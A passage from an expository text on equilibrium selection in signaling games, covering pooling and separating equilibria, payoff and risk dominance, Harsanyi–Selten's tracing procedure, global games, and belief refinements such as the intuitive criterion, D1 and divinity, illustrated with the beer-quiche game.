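If both types send L, the receiver learns nothing and still believes that t₁ has probability 1/2. If he assigns t₁ probability μ after L, his expected payoff is 9μ from a₁ and 8μ + 7(1 − μ) = 7 + μ from a₂, so he prefers a₁ only if μ > 7/8. At μ = 1/2, his expected payoff is 4.5 from a₁ and 7.5 from a₂, so he chooses a₂.

That leaves t₁ with 0. Switching to R would give her 7 or 8, depending on how he responds, so she switches whatever he would believe after the off-path message R. Pooling on L is therefore not an equilibrium. By the same argument with the labels exchanged, t₂ would leave a pool on R.

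The types can't pool by randomizing in the same way either. If both send L with the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, the receiver's belief is 1/2 after either message, so he takes a₂ after L and a₁ after R. Then t₁ strictly prefers R and t₂ strictly prefers L, which leads to the crossed equilibrium. Unlike in cheap talk, babbling is not an equilibrium here, because the messages affect the payoffs.

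### Even odds on types and even odds on equilibria

A probability of one half can enter these games as the prior, which is part of the game's description, or as a player's confidence about which equilibrium the other player has in mind. The game doesn't specify this confidence, and players in equilibrium have no such uncertainty, because Nash equilibrium requires what van Damme calls "common and correct conjectures". He separates the question of which agreements are self-enforcing from the questions of how players reach an agreement and which one they are likely to reach. The prior helps answer the first question, and players' confidence matters for the other two.

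The receiver has to combine the two numbers. Let p be the prior probability of t₁, and let λ be the probability he gives to the sender's using the direct code, with 1 − λ for the crossed code. After he sees L, Bayes' rule gives the odds of t₁ against t₂ as

p/(1 − p) × λ/(1 − λ).

He takes a₁ after L only if these odds are at least 7 to 1, which is equivalent to the 7/8 threshold. After R, the odds of t₂ against t₁ are (1 − p)/p × λ/(1 − λ), and he takes a₂ only if they are at least 7 to 1.

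With equal priors, the first factor is 1 in both cases, so the odds depend only on λ. A receiver who is 90 percent confident in the direct code has odds of 9 to 1 and uses the direct reading. One who is 80 percent confident has odds of 4 to 1 and uses the crossed reading, even though he thinks the direct code is much more likely. If λ is 1/2, the receiver learns nothing from the message.

The prior doesn't affect the sender's choice, because she already knows her type. She uses the direct code if she thinks the receiver will use the direct reading with probability at least 7/8. So if each player thinks the other is equally likely to have either equilibrium in mind, both choose the crossed strategy. They get 7 each, whereas the direct equilibrium would give them 9.

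Because the priors are equal, this game has no pooling equilibrium, and the receiver needs the same confidence after L as after R. Equal priors don't explain why there are two separating equilibria. The equal confidence requirement explains why players might miss the better equilibrium, but it doesn't affect which equilibria exist.

In Kreps's example, the prior and the receiver's confidence in what a message means are easy to confuse because they enter his belief in the same way. Let λ now be his confidence that m₂ means t₁. If he sees m₂, the odds of t₁ are again p/(1 − p) × λ/(1 − λ). When p and λ are both 1/2, the odds are even, and he is willing to toss a coin if the two possible mistakes are equally bad for him. A prior of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.3 also give even odds, but equal priors do so only if λ is also 1/2.

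So far, every type of sender has had the same expectation about the receiver. Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, point out that this is a modeling choice. If the game has one sender who learns her type, her types share one conjecture about how the receiver will respond. If each type is a separate player, their conjectures may differ, which makes it harder to rule strategies out.

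The difference matters for players who are still uncertain. In Kreps's example, t₁ might expect a₂ after m₂ while t₂ expects a₁. Both then stay with m₁, so they pool without any coin toss. If they expect the opposite, both send m₂, and the receiver's action can suit only one of them. In the illustrative game, both types send L if t₁ is confident of the direct reading and t₂ is not. With equal priors, pooling on L is not an equilibrium, but it can still happen while the players' expectations differ.

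### Changing the prior

The multiplicity doesn't depend on the symmetric prior. In the stag hunt table, each cell has the same payoffs whether the type is t₁ or t₂, so the average payoffs don't depend on p. The equilibrium conditions for the two separating equilibria don't depend on p either, because the receiver is certain of the type after every message. The direct and crossed equilibria therefore exist for every prior strictly between 0 and 1, with payoffs of 9 and 7.

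The prior does affect the other equilibria, as three examples show.

| Probability of t₁ | Direct and crossed equilibria | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both exist | Mixed: t₁ sends L with probability 0.875 and t₂ sends R with probability 0.875 |
| 0.7 | Both exist | Mixed: t₁ sends L with probability 0.958 and t₂ sends R with probability 0.681 |
| 0.9 | Both exist | Pooling on L; also a partly pooling equilibrium in which t₂ sends L and t₁ sends L with probability 0.778 |

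In the mixed equilibrium, the receiver still uses the direct reading with probability 7/8 whatever the prior, because this keeps the sender indifferent. The sender's probabilities must change with the prior so that the receiver's belief stays at 7/8 after each message. As t₁ becomes more common, t₂ must send L more often to keep the belief after L from rising above 7/8. When p reaches 7/8, both types always send L, and the mixed equilibrium becomes a pooling one.

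From that point on, pooling on L is an equilibrium. Both types send L, so the receiver keeps his prior belief, and he takes a₁ because t₁ is likely enough. This gives t₁ her maximum of 9 and t₂ a payoff of 8. Type t₂ would get 9 from R if the receiver responded with a₂, but he can deter her by taking a₁ after R as well. That is optimal for him if he believes t₂ is no more likely after R than under the prior. When p is 0.9, the receiver's expected payoff is 8.1, so everyone does better than in the crossed equilibrium.

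The intuitive criterion rejects this pooling equilibrium. Sending R gives t₁ at most 8, which is less than the 9 she gets in equilibrium, so only t₂ could have a reason to send it. If the receiver draws that conclusion, he responds to R with a₂, and t₂ deviates. The criterion does not reject either separating equilibrium, because both messages are sent in each.

An unequal prior also changes how a receiver who doubts the code responds. With λ = 1/2 again and p = 0.9, the odds of t₁ are 9 to 1 after either message, so he always takes a₁. A sender who foresees this sends L whatever her type. Doubt about the code therefore leads to the crossed equilibrium when the types are equally likely, but to pooling when one type is common enough.

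The prior also changes how confident he must be in the direct code, by different amounts for the two messages. At p = 0.7, a confidence of 0.75 is enough for him to take a₁ after L, but he needs 0.942 to take a₂ after R, because R indicates the less common type.

So the multiplicity in this game doesn't come from symmetry. Making the prior unequal enough adds equilibria and removes neither of the separating ones. Both separating equilibria also survive any change that moves each payoff by less than 1/2, because every deviation from them lowers the deviator's payoff by at least 1.

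In Kreps's example, if the priors are equal and the receiver's payoffs are also symmetric, exchanging the types and the actions turns one separating equilibrium into the other. A rule that selects an equilibrium using only the payoffs and the prior must then select pooling, for the same reason that it must select babbling in Lewis's game. An unequal prior breaks this symmetry. If t₁ has probability 0.7, the sender expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 from the equilibrium in which m₂ means t₁, and 0.37 from the one in which it means t₂. Two players who could agree in advance would therefore reserve m₂ for t₁.

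However, all three equilibria still exist, at least if m₁ yields a payoff of 0.1 whatever the receiver does. The pooling equilibrium survives because the receiver may still believe, after the off-path m₂, that the types are equally likely. A sender who already knows she is t₂ still gets 1 from one separating equilibrium and 0.1 from the other, so the one that looked better before she learned her type is worse for her.

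## Payoff dominance and risk dominance as ways to choose

In the illustrative game, the direct equilibrium is payoff dominant because it gives each player 9, compared with 7 in the crossed equilibrium. The crossed equilibrium is risk dominant because it is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, combined the two criteria in a theory that picks one equilibrium in every finite game.

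### The two criteria

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets strictly more in it. The comparison uses only the payoffs players get when they all follow the same equilibrium, so losses from a mismatch don't affect it.

Risk dominance uses only the cost of a mismatch. Suppose two players each choose between A and B, and both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what she gives up if she alone switches. Write d₁(A) and d₂(A) for the players' losses at (A, A), and d₁(B) and d₂(B) for their losses at (B, B). Then (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) if

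d₁(A) × d₂(A) > d₁(B) × d₂(B).

If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

In the illustrative game, each player loses 1 by deviating alone from the direct equilibrium and 7 by deviating alone from the crossed one. The products of the two players' losses are 1 × 1 = 1 and 7 × 7 = 49, so the crossed equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select the same equilibrium. Ebert, Kadane and colleagues compare two games in *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection*. In both, a risky action pays 10 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise. When the safe action always pays 9, the product of the players' deviation losses is 1 for the risky equilibrium and 81 for the safe one, so the criteria conflict. When the safe action always pays 1, the products are reversed, and the risky equilibrium is both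 payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

The products measure how much doubt the players can tolerate. As van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out, player i should choose A only if she gives the other player's choosing A a probability of at least

qᵢ = dᵢ(B) / (dᵢ(A) + dᵢ(B)).

The condition on the products is equivalent to q₁ + q₂ < 1. In a symmetric game the two thresholds are the same, so (A, A) risk-dominates exactly when A is the best reply to a 50:50 chance of A and B. In the illustrative game both thresholds are 7/8. Against a 50:50 chance of the two strategies, the direct strategy has an average payoff of 4.5 and the crossed strategy 7.5.

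The 50:50 reading can fail when the players' stakes differ. If q₁ is 0.6 and q₂ is 0.3, their sum is below 1, so (A, A) risk-dominates, even though player 1 would choose B if player 2 seemed equally likely to choose A or B. Player 2's willingness to choose A outweighs player 1's reluctance.

Harsanyi and Selten show that risk dominance is the only rule for two-by-two games that meets four conditions. The rule must give exactly one of three results, which are the first equilibrium, the second equilibrium or a tie. It must declare a tie when the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. It may depend only on which strategy is best for each player against each belief about the other's play. Finally, if the rule selects an equilibrium or declares a tie, raising a player's payoff at that equilibrium, or at either one in a tie, must lead the rule to select it.

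In Lewis's game, payoff dominance rules out babbling but doesn't distinguish between the two signaling systems. Risk dominance doesn't either, because every deviation loss is 1, which makes the two products of deviation losses equal.

### How Harsanyi and Selten's theory works

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game using only the game's mathematical structure. Relabeling the players or strategies must therefore leave the selected equilibrium unchanged, apart from the labels. A symmetric game must also have a symmetric solution, even if all its symmetric equilibria have low payoffs.

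The procedure has many branches, but its main steps are these:

1. Replace the game with one in which each player takes every action by mistake with a small probability ε. No message is then off-path.
2. Simplify. Solve any self-contained part of the game first, then remove each action that is a best reply less often than some other action, and merge duplicates.
3. Collect the candidates. These come from the smallest sets of strategies that already contain every best reply to beliefs about the set. A strict equilibrium forms such a set by itself.
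4. Compare the candidates in pairs, by payoff dominance first and risk dominance second, and drop the ones that lose.
5. If several remain, average their strategies, treat the average as the players' initial expectation, and find the equilibrium to which that expectation leads.

The solution of the original game is the limit as ε goes to zero.

The product formula defines risk dominance only in two-by-two games. For other games, Harsanyi and Selten imagine players who know that the solution is one of two equilibria but don't know which. Each player assigns probability z to the others' playing the first and 1 − z to their playing the second, then picks a best reply. The others don't know her z, so they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In the illustrative game, the direct strategy is best only when z exceeds 7/8, so each player initially expects the other to play direct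 with probability 1/8 and crossed with probability 7/8.

The tracing procedure then turns these expectations into an equilibrium. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, a player's payoff is a weighted average, with weight 1 − t on playing against the initial expectation and weight t on playing against the other player's current plan. At t = 0 the direct strategy yields 1.125 and the crossed strategy 7.125, so both players plan to play crossed. These plans are best replies to each other, so neither player revises as t rises to 1, and the procedure selects the crossed equilibrium. The result is the same if the players consider each type's choice and each response separately, with equally likely types.

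Revision matters when the first plans don't match. Suppose the sender begins by expecting the direct reading with probability 0.95, while the receiver expects the direct code with probability 0.5. She plans the direct code and he plans the crossed reading. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's actual plan. She would switch when t reaches about 0.08, and he would not switch until 0.75, so she switches first. Both are then playing crossed, and the process stops.

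Because payoff dominance takes precedence in step 4, the 1988 theory does not reach this comparison in the illustrative game. It selects the direct equilibrium, with its payoff of 9. Harsanyi later changed his mind. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, derives from this a theoretical probability for each equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the highest probability. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi also proposed making no payoff comparisons and looking for the least risky of all the equilibria at once. That approach selects the crossed equilibrium in the illustrative game.

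### What the theory selects in signaling games

The 1988 theory selects babbling in Lewis's game. The candidates are the two signaling systems, and neither dominates the other, so the theory breaks the tie using their average, in which the sender chooses messages at random and the receiver chooses actions at random. When the types are equally likely, this average is already an equilibrium. The theory therefore recommends the worst equilibrium even though it puts payoff dominance first, because payoff dominance only compares the candidates, and babbling is introduced after that comparison. When the ford is added, the same steps lead the driver to take the ford.

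The 1995 theory does little better. According to Silva's *Essays on Equilibrium Selection and Game Theory* (2019), players who can talk beforehand choose among tied equilibria by a fair lottery, but the solution is undefined if they can't. So if the two signaling systems tie, the theory gives no solution for strangers who can't talk beforehand.

Mitzkewitz (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games*, works out the 1988 solution for almost every game of a small class. The sender has two types, and each either ends the game with an "outside" move or makes an "inside" move, after which the receiver chooses between two responses. After simplification, eight kinds of game remain. Six have a single candidate. The other two have two candidates, and in each candidate a different type goes inside and gains from it. Payoff dominance therefore cannot choose between them, and the tracing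 procedure decides. For some payoffs, the result depends on whether the receiver or one of the sender's types would be the first to revise its strategy.

Kreps's example belongs to this class, with the cloth as the inside move and the bare post as the outside move. Suppose the driver shares the scout's payoffs, which are 1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch and 0.1 for the ford. Only the two separating equilibria are candidates, because the pooling equilibrium depends on the receiver randomizing with probabilities near one half, and he has no incentive to keep them there.

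If t₁ has probability 0.7, the procedure starts by assuming that the receiver will take a₁ with probability 0.7. Type t₁ then expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from tying the cloth, so it does. Type t₂ expects −0.4 and leaves the post bare. The receiver's best response to the cloth is a₁, so the players are already in the equilibrium in which the cloth means t₁. The theory selects this equilibrium whenever the prior probability of t₁ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the candidate equilibria are tied, and the theory selects pooling, where everyone gets 0.1. Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.51 therefore raises t₁'s payoff from 0.1 to 1.

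This jump is hard to defend as a description of behavior, since nobody could tell a prior of 0.51 from one of 0.5. Such jumps are not unusual in the theory. Van Damme describes how Werner Güth and Selten applied it to the sale of an artwork that may be a forgery, where only the seller knows whether it is. The price jumps at certain parameter values, and Güth and Selten admit they have no plausible explanation for this.

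Güth and van Damme (1989), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Spence Signaling Game*, find that Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects an equilibrium proposed by Charles Wilson, the one that the more productive worker likes best. If productivities are 1 and 2, she buys one unit of education in the cheapest separating equilibrium, which costs her 0.5 and leaves her with 1.5. If nobody buys education, everyone's wage is 1 + q, where q is the share of more productive workers. So she buys education when q is below 1/2 and skips it when q is above 1/2. As q rises past 1/2, a less productive worker's wage jumps from 1 to about 1.5.

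The theory reaches this result without using payoff dominance. When less productive workers are rare, pooling without education is the only candidate. Once they are common enough, the least-cost separating equilibrium also becomes a candidate and risk-dominates pooling. As intended, the theory reduces a continuum of equilibria to one that economists had already found sensible for other reasons.

### Is it rational to expect the better equilibrium?

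The usual argument for payoff dominance starts by supposing that the players can talk before they play. Both prefer 9 to 7, so they would agree on the direct equilibrium, and neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. Each player can work this out without talking and knows that the other can too, so they should act as if they had agreed.

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, trace this argument to Schelling and reply that it comes close to assuming collective rationality. The sender chooses alone, and a shared wish for 9 doesn't give her the 7/8 confidence in the receiver that the direct code requires. He needs the same confidence in her. Gilbert's objection to salience had the same form: a reason that works only if the other player acts on it can't get either of them started.

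Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would accept a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The better equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90 percent sure that the stranger will too. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after a conversation. Robert Aumann doubted that conversation would help in stag hunts of this kind, because a player who intends to play safe still gains by persuading the other to take the risk.

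Another objection comes from the condition that only best replies should matter. When the receiver uses the direct reading, the sender gets 9 or 8, depending on her code. Subtracting 8 from both payoffs doesn't change which code is better for her. If we do this for both players, the illustrative game becomes this one.

| Sender's code | Direct reading | Crossed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
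| Crossed | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player's best strategy for any given belief is the same as before, so the threshold is still 7/8. But the crossed equilibrium is now payoff-dominant. Payoff dominance thus depends on amounts that a player receives because of the other's choice, regardless of her own. This should trouble anyone who thinks that rational choice depends only on one's own options and beliefs.

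A defender can reply that the amounts affect beliefs. In the original game, the receiver knows that both players would be better off with the direct equilibrium, so he may expect the sender to aim for it. This is a reasonable guess about many people, but it is a guess about their psychology. Harsanyi and Selten conceded the point in their postscript, writing that anyone who regards payoff dominance as part of rationality has to build it into the concept from the start.

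Collective reasoning has another difficulty when there are more than two players. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can take an outside option that pays everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 play a coordination game. One equilibrium of that game pays all three players 2, and the other pays players 1 and 2 each 3 and player 3 nothing. All three would agree to aim for 2 each. But once player 3 has let them play, players 1 and 2 have the same collective reason to choose the equilibrium that pays them 3 each. Player 3 should foresee this and take the outside option.

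Experiments give payoff dominance limited support. Van Damme and Carlsson cite coordination experiments in which participants often failed to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and Ebert and colleagues judge that experiments on balance support risk dominance. Neither criterion predicts well in every game. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a two-by-two game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half of the participants chose its strategy. Silva interprets the evidence as showing that the weight people give each criterion depends on the spread of payoffs in the game. He therefore combines risk and expected payoff in a single measure. This measure also makes the solution of Spence's game depend on the firms' prior.

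### Risk dominance beyond two strategies

Risk dominance assumes that the players have narrowed the possibilities down to two equilibria, that they treat every degree of confidence in the other player as equally likely, and that they revise their plans as the tracing procedure prescribes. Van Damme and Carlsson call this rule somewhat ad hoc because it postulates the players' uncertainty without explaining where it comes from. Silva similarly objects that the tracing procedure is only one of many ways players might deliberate.

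The first premise causes problems once there are three equilibria. Suppose two players each choose one of three conventions in a symmetric game, with the following payoffs to the row player.

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Matching on any convention is a strict equilibrium that pays 5. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, A pays 3.5 on average and B pays 2.5, so A risk-dominates B. By the same calculation, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A. Payoff dominance can't break this cycle because all three conventions pay the same. Relabeling A as B, B as C and C as A doesn't change the game, so Harsanyi and Selten's theory must give each convention a probability of one third. Each player's expected payoff is then 7/3, less than half of the 5 they would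 get from any of the conventions.

The criterion of p-dominance is stricter and avoids cycles, but it may select no equilibrium. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best reply whenever she believes that the others will play their part with probability at least p. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below 1/2. In the illustrative game, the crossed equilibrium is p-dominant for p of at least 1/8, and the direct one only for p of at least 7/8. In the game with three conventions, no equilibrium is p-dominant for p below 5/8, because a player who expects A with probability slightly above 1/2 and C otherwise may do better with C.

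Selection rules that agree in two-player games can disagree when there are more players. Suppose each of n players can take a safe payoff of x, between 0 and 1, or a risky action that pays 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise. With two players, the risky equilibrium is risk-dominant when x is below 1/2. With three, Harsanyi and Selten's definition requires (1 − x)² > x, so x must be below about 0.38. A rule proposed by Güth sets the limit at 1/2 for any number of players, while the analysis of payoff uncertainty described below sets it at 1/3 for three players. At x = 0.35, Harsanyi and Selten's definition and Güth's rule therefore select the risky action, and the payoff-uncertainty analysis selects the safe one. These differences matter for signaling games because theorists often count each type of sender as a separate player.

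Van Damme also reports a result by Henk Norde and colleagues that casts doubt on the search for a selection rule. A rule is consistent if, when some players commit to its solution, the rest of that solution is still the rule's solution for the other players. Norde and colleagues prove that a consistent rule must accept every Nash equilibrium if it always selects something and maximizes payoffs in one-person games, so a theorist who wants a unique answer has to give up consistency.

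### Whose payoffs count

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player does better in it. In a signaling game, this depends on whether we count the sender as one player or each of her types as a separate player. If the sender is one player, we compare her expected payoffs ex ante, before she learns her type, by averaging over the types using the prior. If each type is a player, the equilibrium has to be better for both types. Mitzkewitz takes this second approach, following Harsanyi's work of the 1960s.

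Whether we compare the sender's payoffs ex ante or type by type, the direct equilibrium ranks above the crossed one, because it gives both types 9 instead of 7. The two comparisons give different results for pooling. When t₁ has probability 0.9, the illustrative game has a pooling equilibrium that gives 9 to t₁, 8 to t₂ and 8.1 to the receiver. The sender's ex ante payoff is then 8.9, so the direct equilibrium, which gives everyone 9, payoff-dominates pooling ex ante. It doesn't do so type by type, because t₁ gets 9 in both equilibria.

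The disagreement between the ex ante and type-by-type comparisons matters more in Kreps's example. If the types are equally likely and the receiver shares the sender's payoffs, each separating equilibrium is worth 0.55 ex ante and pooling is worth 0.1, so the ex ante comparison eliminates pooling. Pooling survives the type-by-type comparison because the type that still sends m₁ in a separating equilibrium gets 0.1 either way. When t₁ has probability 0.7, the ex ante comparison also selects the separating equilibrium in which m₂ means t₁. The type-by-type comparison can't rank the two separating equilibria, because t₂ prefers the other one.

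In Spence's game the two comparisons can favor opposite equilibria. A worker who didn't yet know her productivity would always prefer pooling, because she would expect 1 + q from pooling without education and 1 + q/2 from the separating equilibrium with the least education. A worker who knows she is the more productive type prefers to separate whenever q is below 1/2, and Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects separation under the same condition. Firms are indifferent because they expect no profit in either equilibrium.

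The right comparison seems to depend on the situation the model represents. A scout and a driver who work together every week meet both types of river, and they could choose a code before either bridge collapses. Each will earn the average payoff across the two types, so they have good reason to compare equilibria by that average. But a less productive worker was never uncertain about her type, so a high average payoff across types gives her no reason to accept an equilibrium.

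### Uncertainty about payoffs

Harsanyi and Selten assume the uniform beliefs that lead to risk dominance. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derive them from a small uncertainty about the payoffs. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range, and each player observes them with a slight error. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in two-by-two games, as the errors approach zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves each player with the risk-dominant choice.

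To see how the elimination works in the illustrative game, replace the payoff of 7 in the stag hunt with x and the payoff of 8 with x + 1. If a player thinks the other will play direct with probability r, the direct strategy has an expected payoff of 9r and the crossed strategy has one of x + r, so the advantage of the crossed strategy is x − 8r. Suppose x could be anything from −1 to 10, and each player observes it with a tiny error.

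If x is above 8, the crossed strategy is better whatever the other player does. A player who observes a value just under 8 thinks there is about a one-half chance that the other observed a higher value and will certainly play crossed. Her r is therefore at most about 1/2, so the advantage of crossed is at least about 8 − 4 = 4, and she plays it too. Everyone knows this, so the same argument applies to a player who observes a slightly lower value. It continues downward as long as x − 4, the advantage when r = 1/2, is positive.

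The same argument works from the other end. The direct strategy is always better when x is below 0, and the range in which players choose it extends upward until x reaches 4. So players choose direct when they observe less than 4 and crossed when they observe more. When x is 7, both players know the payoffs almost exactly, and both know that the direct equilibrium would give them more. They still choose crossed, because they lack common knowledge of the payoffs.

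This supplies the justification that the tracing procedure lacked. The 50:50 belief now comes from each player's inability to tell whose observation is higher, and van Damme and Carlsson show that in two-by-two games the result doesn't depend on the details of the errors. It does depend on the range of possible payoffs, because if everyone knew that x lay between 1 and 7.9, neither strategy would ever be dominant and the elimination couldn't start.

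The result is also weaker outside two-by-two games. Van Damme and Carlsson found that in games with more players, different forms of payoff uncertainty can select very different equilibria. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extends the argument to games with many actions. It shows that when players lack common knowledge, an equilibrium is the unique outcome if it is p-dominant for a p below the "belief potential", a threshold that depends on how the players' information is structured. The crossed equilibrium easily meets such conditions, but some games, like the one with three conventions, have no equilibrium that is p-dominant for a low p.

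Signaling games raise a further problem because the receiver's information comes from the sender's choice. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, note that global games often have several equilibria again when the information arises within the game. In Lewis's game, uncertainty about payoffs can't select a code at all, because payoffs depend on the type and the action but never on the message, so the messages white and red remain interchangeable however the payoffs vary.

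Uncertainty about the message itself can rule out more equilibria. Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, suppose that the receiver perceives the sender's signal with a small error. In the games they study, the receiver has two actions and the signal can be any number in an interval, such as an amount of education. These games have a continuum of equilibria that pass a demanding test on beliefs after off-path messages, but often only one survives when the error is introduced.

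## What restrictions on beliefs can settle

Economists who study costly signals usually choose among equilibria by restricting what the receiver may believe after an off-path message. In Spence's game, this can cut a continuum of equilibria down to one. It narrows the set much less in the game between the scout and the driver, because they use both of their messages and so neither is off-path.

### Beer and quiche

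In the standard example, from Cho and Kreps, a sender eats breakfast in view of a receiver, who then decides whether to challenge her to a duel. She is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1. Surly senders prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. She gets 1 for eating the breakfast she prefers and 2 for avoiding the duel. The receiver gets 1 if he fights a wimp or leaves a surly sender alone, and 0 otherwise, so he fights only if he thinks the probability that she is a wimp is at least 1/2. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

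| Type and breakfast | Receiver fights | Receiver doesn't fight |
|---|---|---|
| Surly, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Surly, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Wimp, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Wimp, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

The types can't separate in equilibrium. If only surly senders had beer, the receiver would fight everyone who had quiche, so a wimp would get 1 from quiche but 2 from beer. If only wimps had beer, the receiver would fight beer drinkers, so a wimp would do better with quiche.

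In one of the two pooling equilibria, everybody has beer. The receiver learns nothing, still thinks the sender is surly with probability 0.9, and doesn't fight. Surly senders get 3 and wimps get 2. A wimp would switch to quiche if the receiver wouldn't fight him for it, so the equilibrium requires the receiver to fight quiche eaters with probability at least 1/2. He is willing to do that if he believes an unexpected quiche eater is at least as likely to be a wimp as surly.

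In the other equilibrium, everybody has quiche, surly senders get 2 and wimps get 3. The receiver must plan to fight beer drinkers with probability at least 1/2, because otherwise a surly sender would have beer. So he must believe that anyone who unexpectedly orders beer is probably a wimp. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief, even though wimps dislike beer and make up only a tenth of the senders.

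The intuitive criterion rules it out in two steps. Take an equilibrium and an off-path message m.

1. Find the types that could not gain from m. These are the types whose equilibrium payoff is higher than anything they could get from m, as long as the receiver's response is optimal for some belief. The receiver should give them probability zero after m.
2. Look at the responses that are optimal for beliefs about the remaining types. If some type would do better than in equilibrium under every one of these responses, the equilibrium fails.

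In the quiche equilibrium, beer is the off-path message. A wimp gets 3 in equilibrium and at most 2 from beer, so step 1 excludes wimps. A surly sender gets 2 in equilibrium and could get 3 from beer, so she remains. In step 2 the receiver doesn't fight, because he believes that the beer drinker is surly. The surly sender therefore gains by switching to beer, and the equilibrium fails.

In the beer equilibrium, the off-path message is quiche. A surly sender gets 3 in equilibrium and could get at most 2 from quiche, so step 1 excludes her. The receiver concludes that a quiche eater is a wimp and fights. The wimp would then get 1 from quiche instead of her equilibrium 2, so she stays with beer. The equilibrium therefore satisfies the criterion, which also gives a good reason for the belief that the equilibrium depends on.

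### The same game with equal priors

Suppose instead that half of the senders are wimps. If all senders eat the same breakfast, the receiver's belief stays at 1/2, and he is indifferent between fighting and not fighting. He may fight with any probability, and each probability can give a different equilibrium.

Let q be the probability that the receiver fights after the common breakfast. If the common breakfast is beer, a surly sender gets 3 − 2q and a wimp gets 2 − 2q. A wimp stays with beer if the receiver fights quiche eaters with probability at least q + 1/2, which is possible for every q from 0 to 1/2. The quiche equilibria have the same range, with the payoffs of the two types exchanged, so each of the two equilibria has become a continuum.

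The intuitive criterion removes all but one of the quiche equilibria. When q is below 1/2, a wimp's payoff of 3 − 2q is more than the most she could get from beer, which is 2, so the earlier argument applies. When q is exactly 1/2, she gets 2, so the criterion can't exclude her and the equilibrium survives.

All the beer equilibria survive too, including those in which the receiver fights beer drinkers half the time. They differ only in what he does after beer. Both types of sender drink beer, so Bayes' rule fixes his belief after beer at 1/2, and restrictions on beliefs cannot rule out any of these equilibria. His expected payoff is 1/2 in all of them, so he has no reason to prefer one, although both types of sender would prefer that he never fight.

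A small change in the prior leaves only one equilibrium outcome. If the sender is surly with probability 0.51, the receiver strictly prefers not to fight when both types have the same breakfast, and the criterion leaves only the beer equilibrium, in which the surly sender gets 3 and the wimp gets 2. If the probability is 0.49, pooling is impossible and the game has a single equilibrium. All surly senders and about 96 percent of wimps have beer, which makes the receiver indifferent about fighting beer drinkers. He fights half of them and every quiche eater, so the surly sender gets 2 and the wimp gets 1. These outcomes are the two ends of the continuum at equal priors.

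### Divinity, D1 and stability

The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if the off-path message could not help it. Often the message could help every type, but some types more readily than others. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He 2016) gives an example with two equally likely types, high and low. If the sender stays out, everyone gets 0. If the sender goes in, the receiver responds with "up" or "down". The high type gets 2 from up and −2 from down, and the low type gets 1 from up and −3 from down. The receiver prefers up if the probability of the high type exceeds 1/3.

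Both types staying out is an equilibrium if the receiver believes that anyone who goes in is probably the low type and therefore responds with down. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion because up gives each type a payoff above 0, so both could gain from going in. But going in is worthwhile for the low type only if the probability of up is at least 3/4, while the high type needs a probability only a little above 1/2, so the high type has a stronger incentive to go in whenever the low type has any.

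The D1 criterion, also from Cho and Kreps, turns this comparison into a rule. If one type strictly gains from a message under every response that would leave another type no worse off, the receiver should give the second type probability zero. Here the receiver must believe that a sender who goes in is the high type, so he plays up and the equilibrium fails. D1 also removes the one quiche equilibrium that survived above.

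Divinity, from Banks and Sobel, is a weaker restriction. The receiver must not lower the odds of the type keener to deviate below the prior odds, but he needn't exclude the other type. In the example, the priors are equal, so he must give the high type a probability of at least 1/2. This is more than 1/3, so divinity also rules out the equilibrium. Universal divinity, a stricter version, puts all the weight on the types most likely to deviate, whatever the prior.

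Divinity and universal divinity give different results in a game from *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter, 1990). The two types are equally likely, and t₂ is more willing to send the off-path message. The response that deters both types from sending it is optimal for the receiver when he assigns t₂ a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Divinity lets him keep his belief at 1/2, so the equilibrium survives. Universal divinity requires him to assign t₂ probability 1, which is outside that range, so the equilibrium fails.

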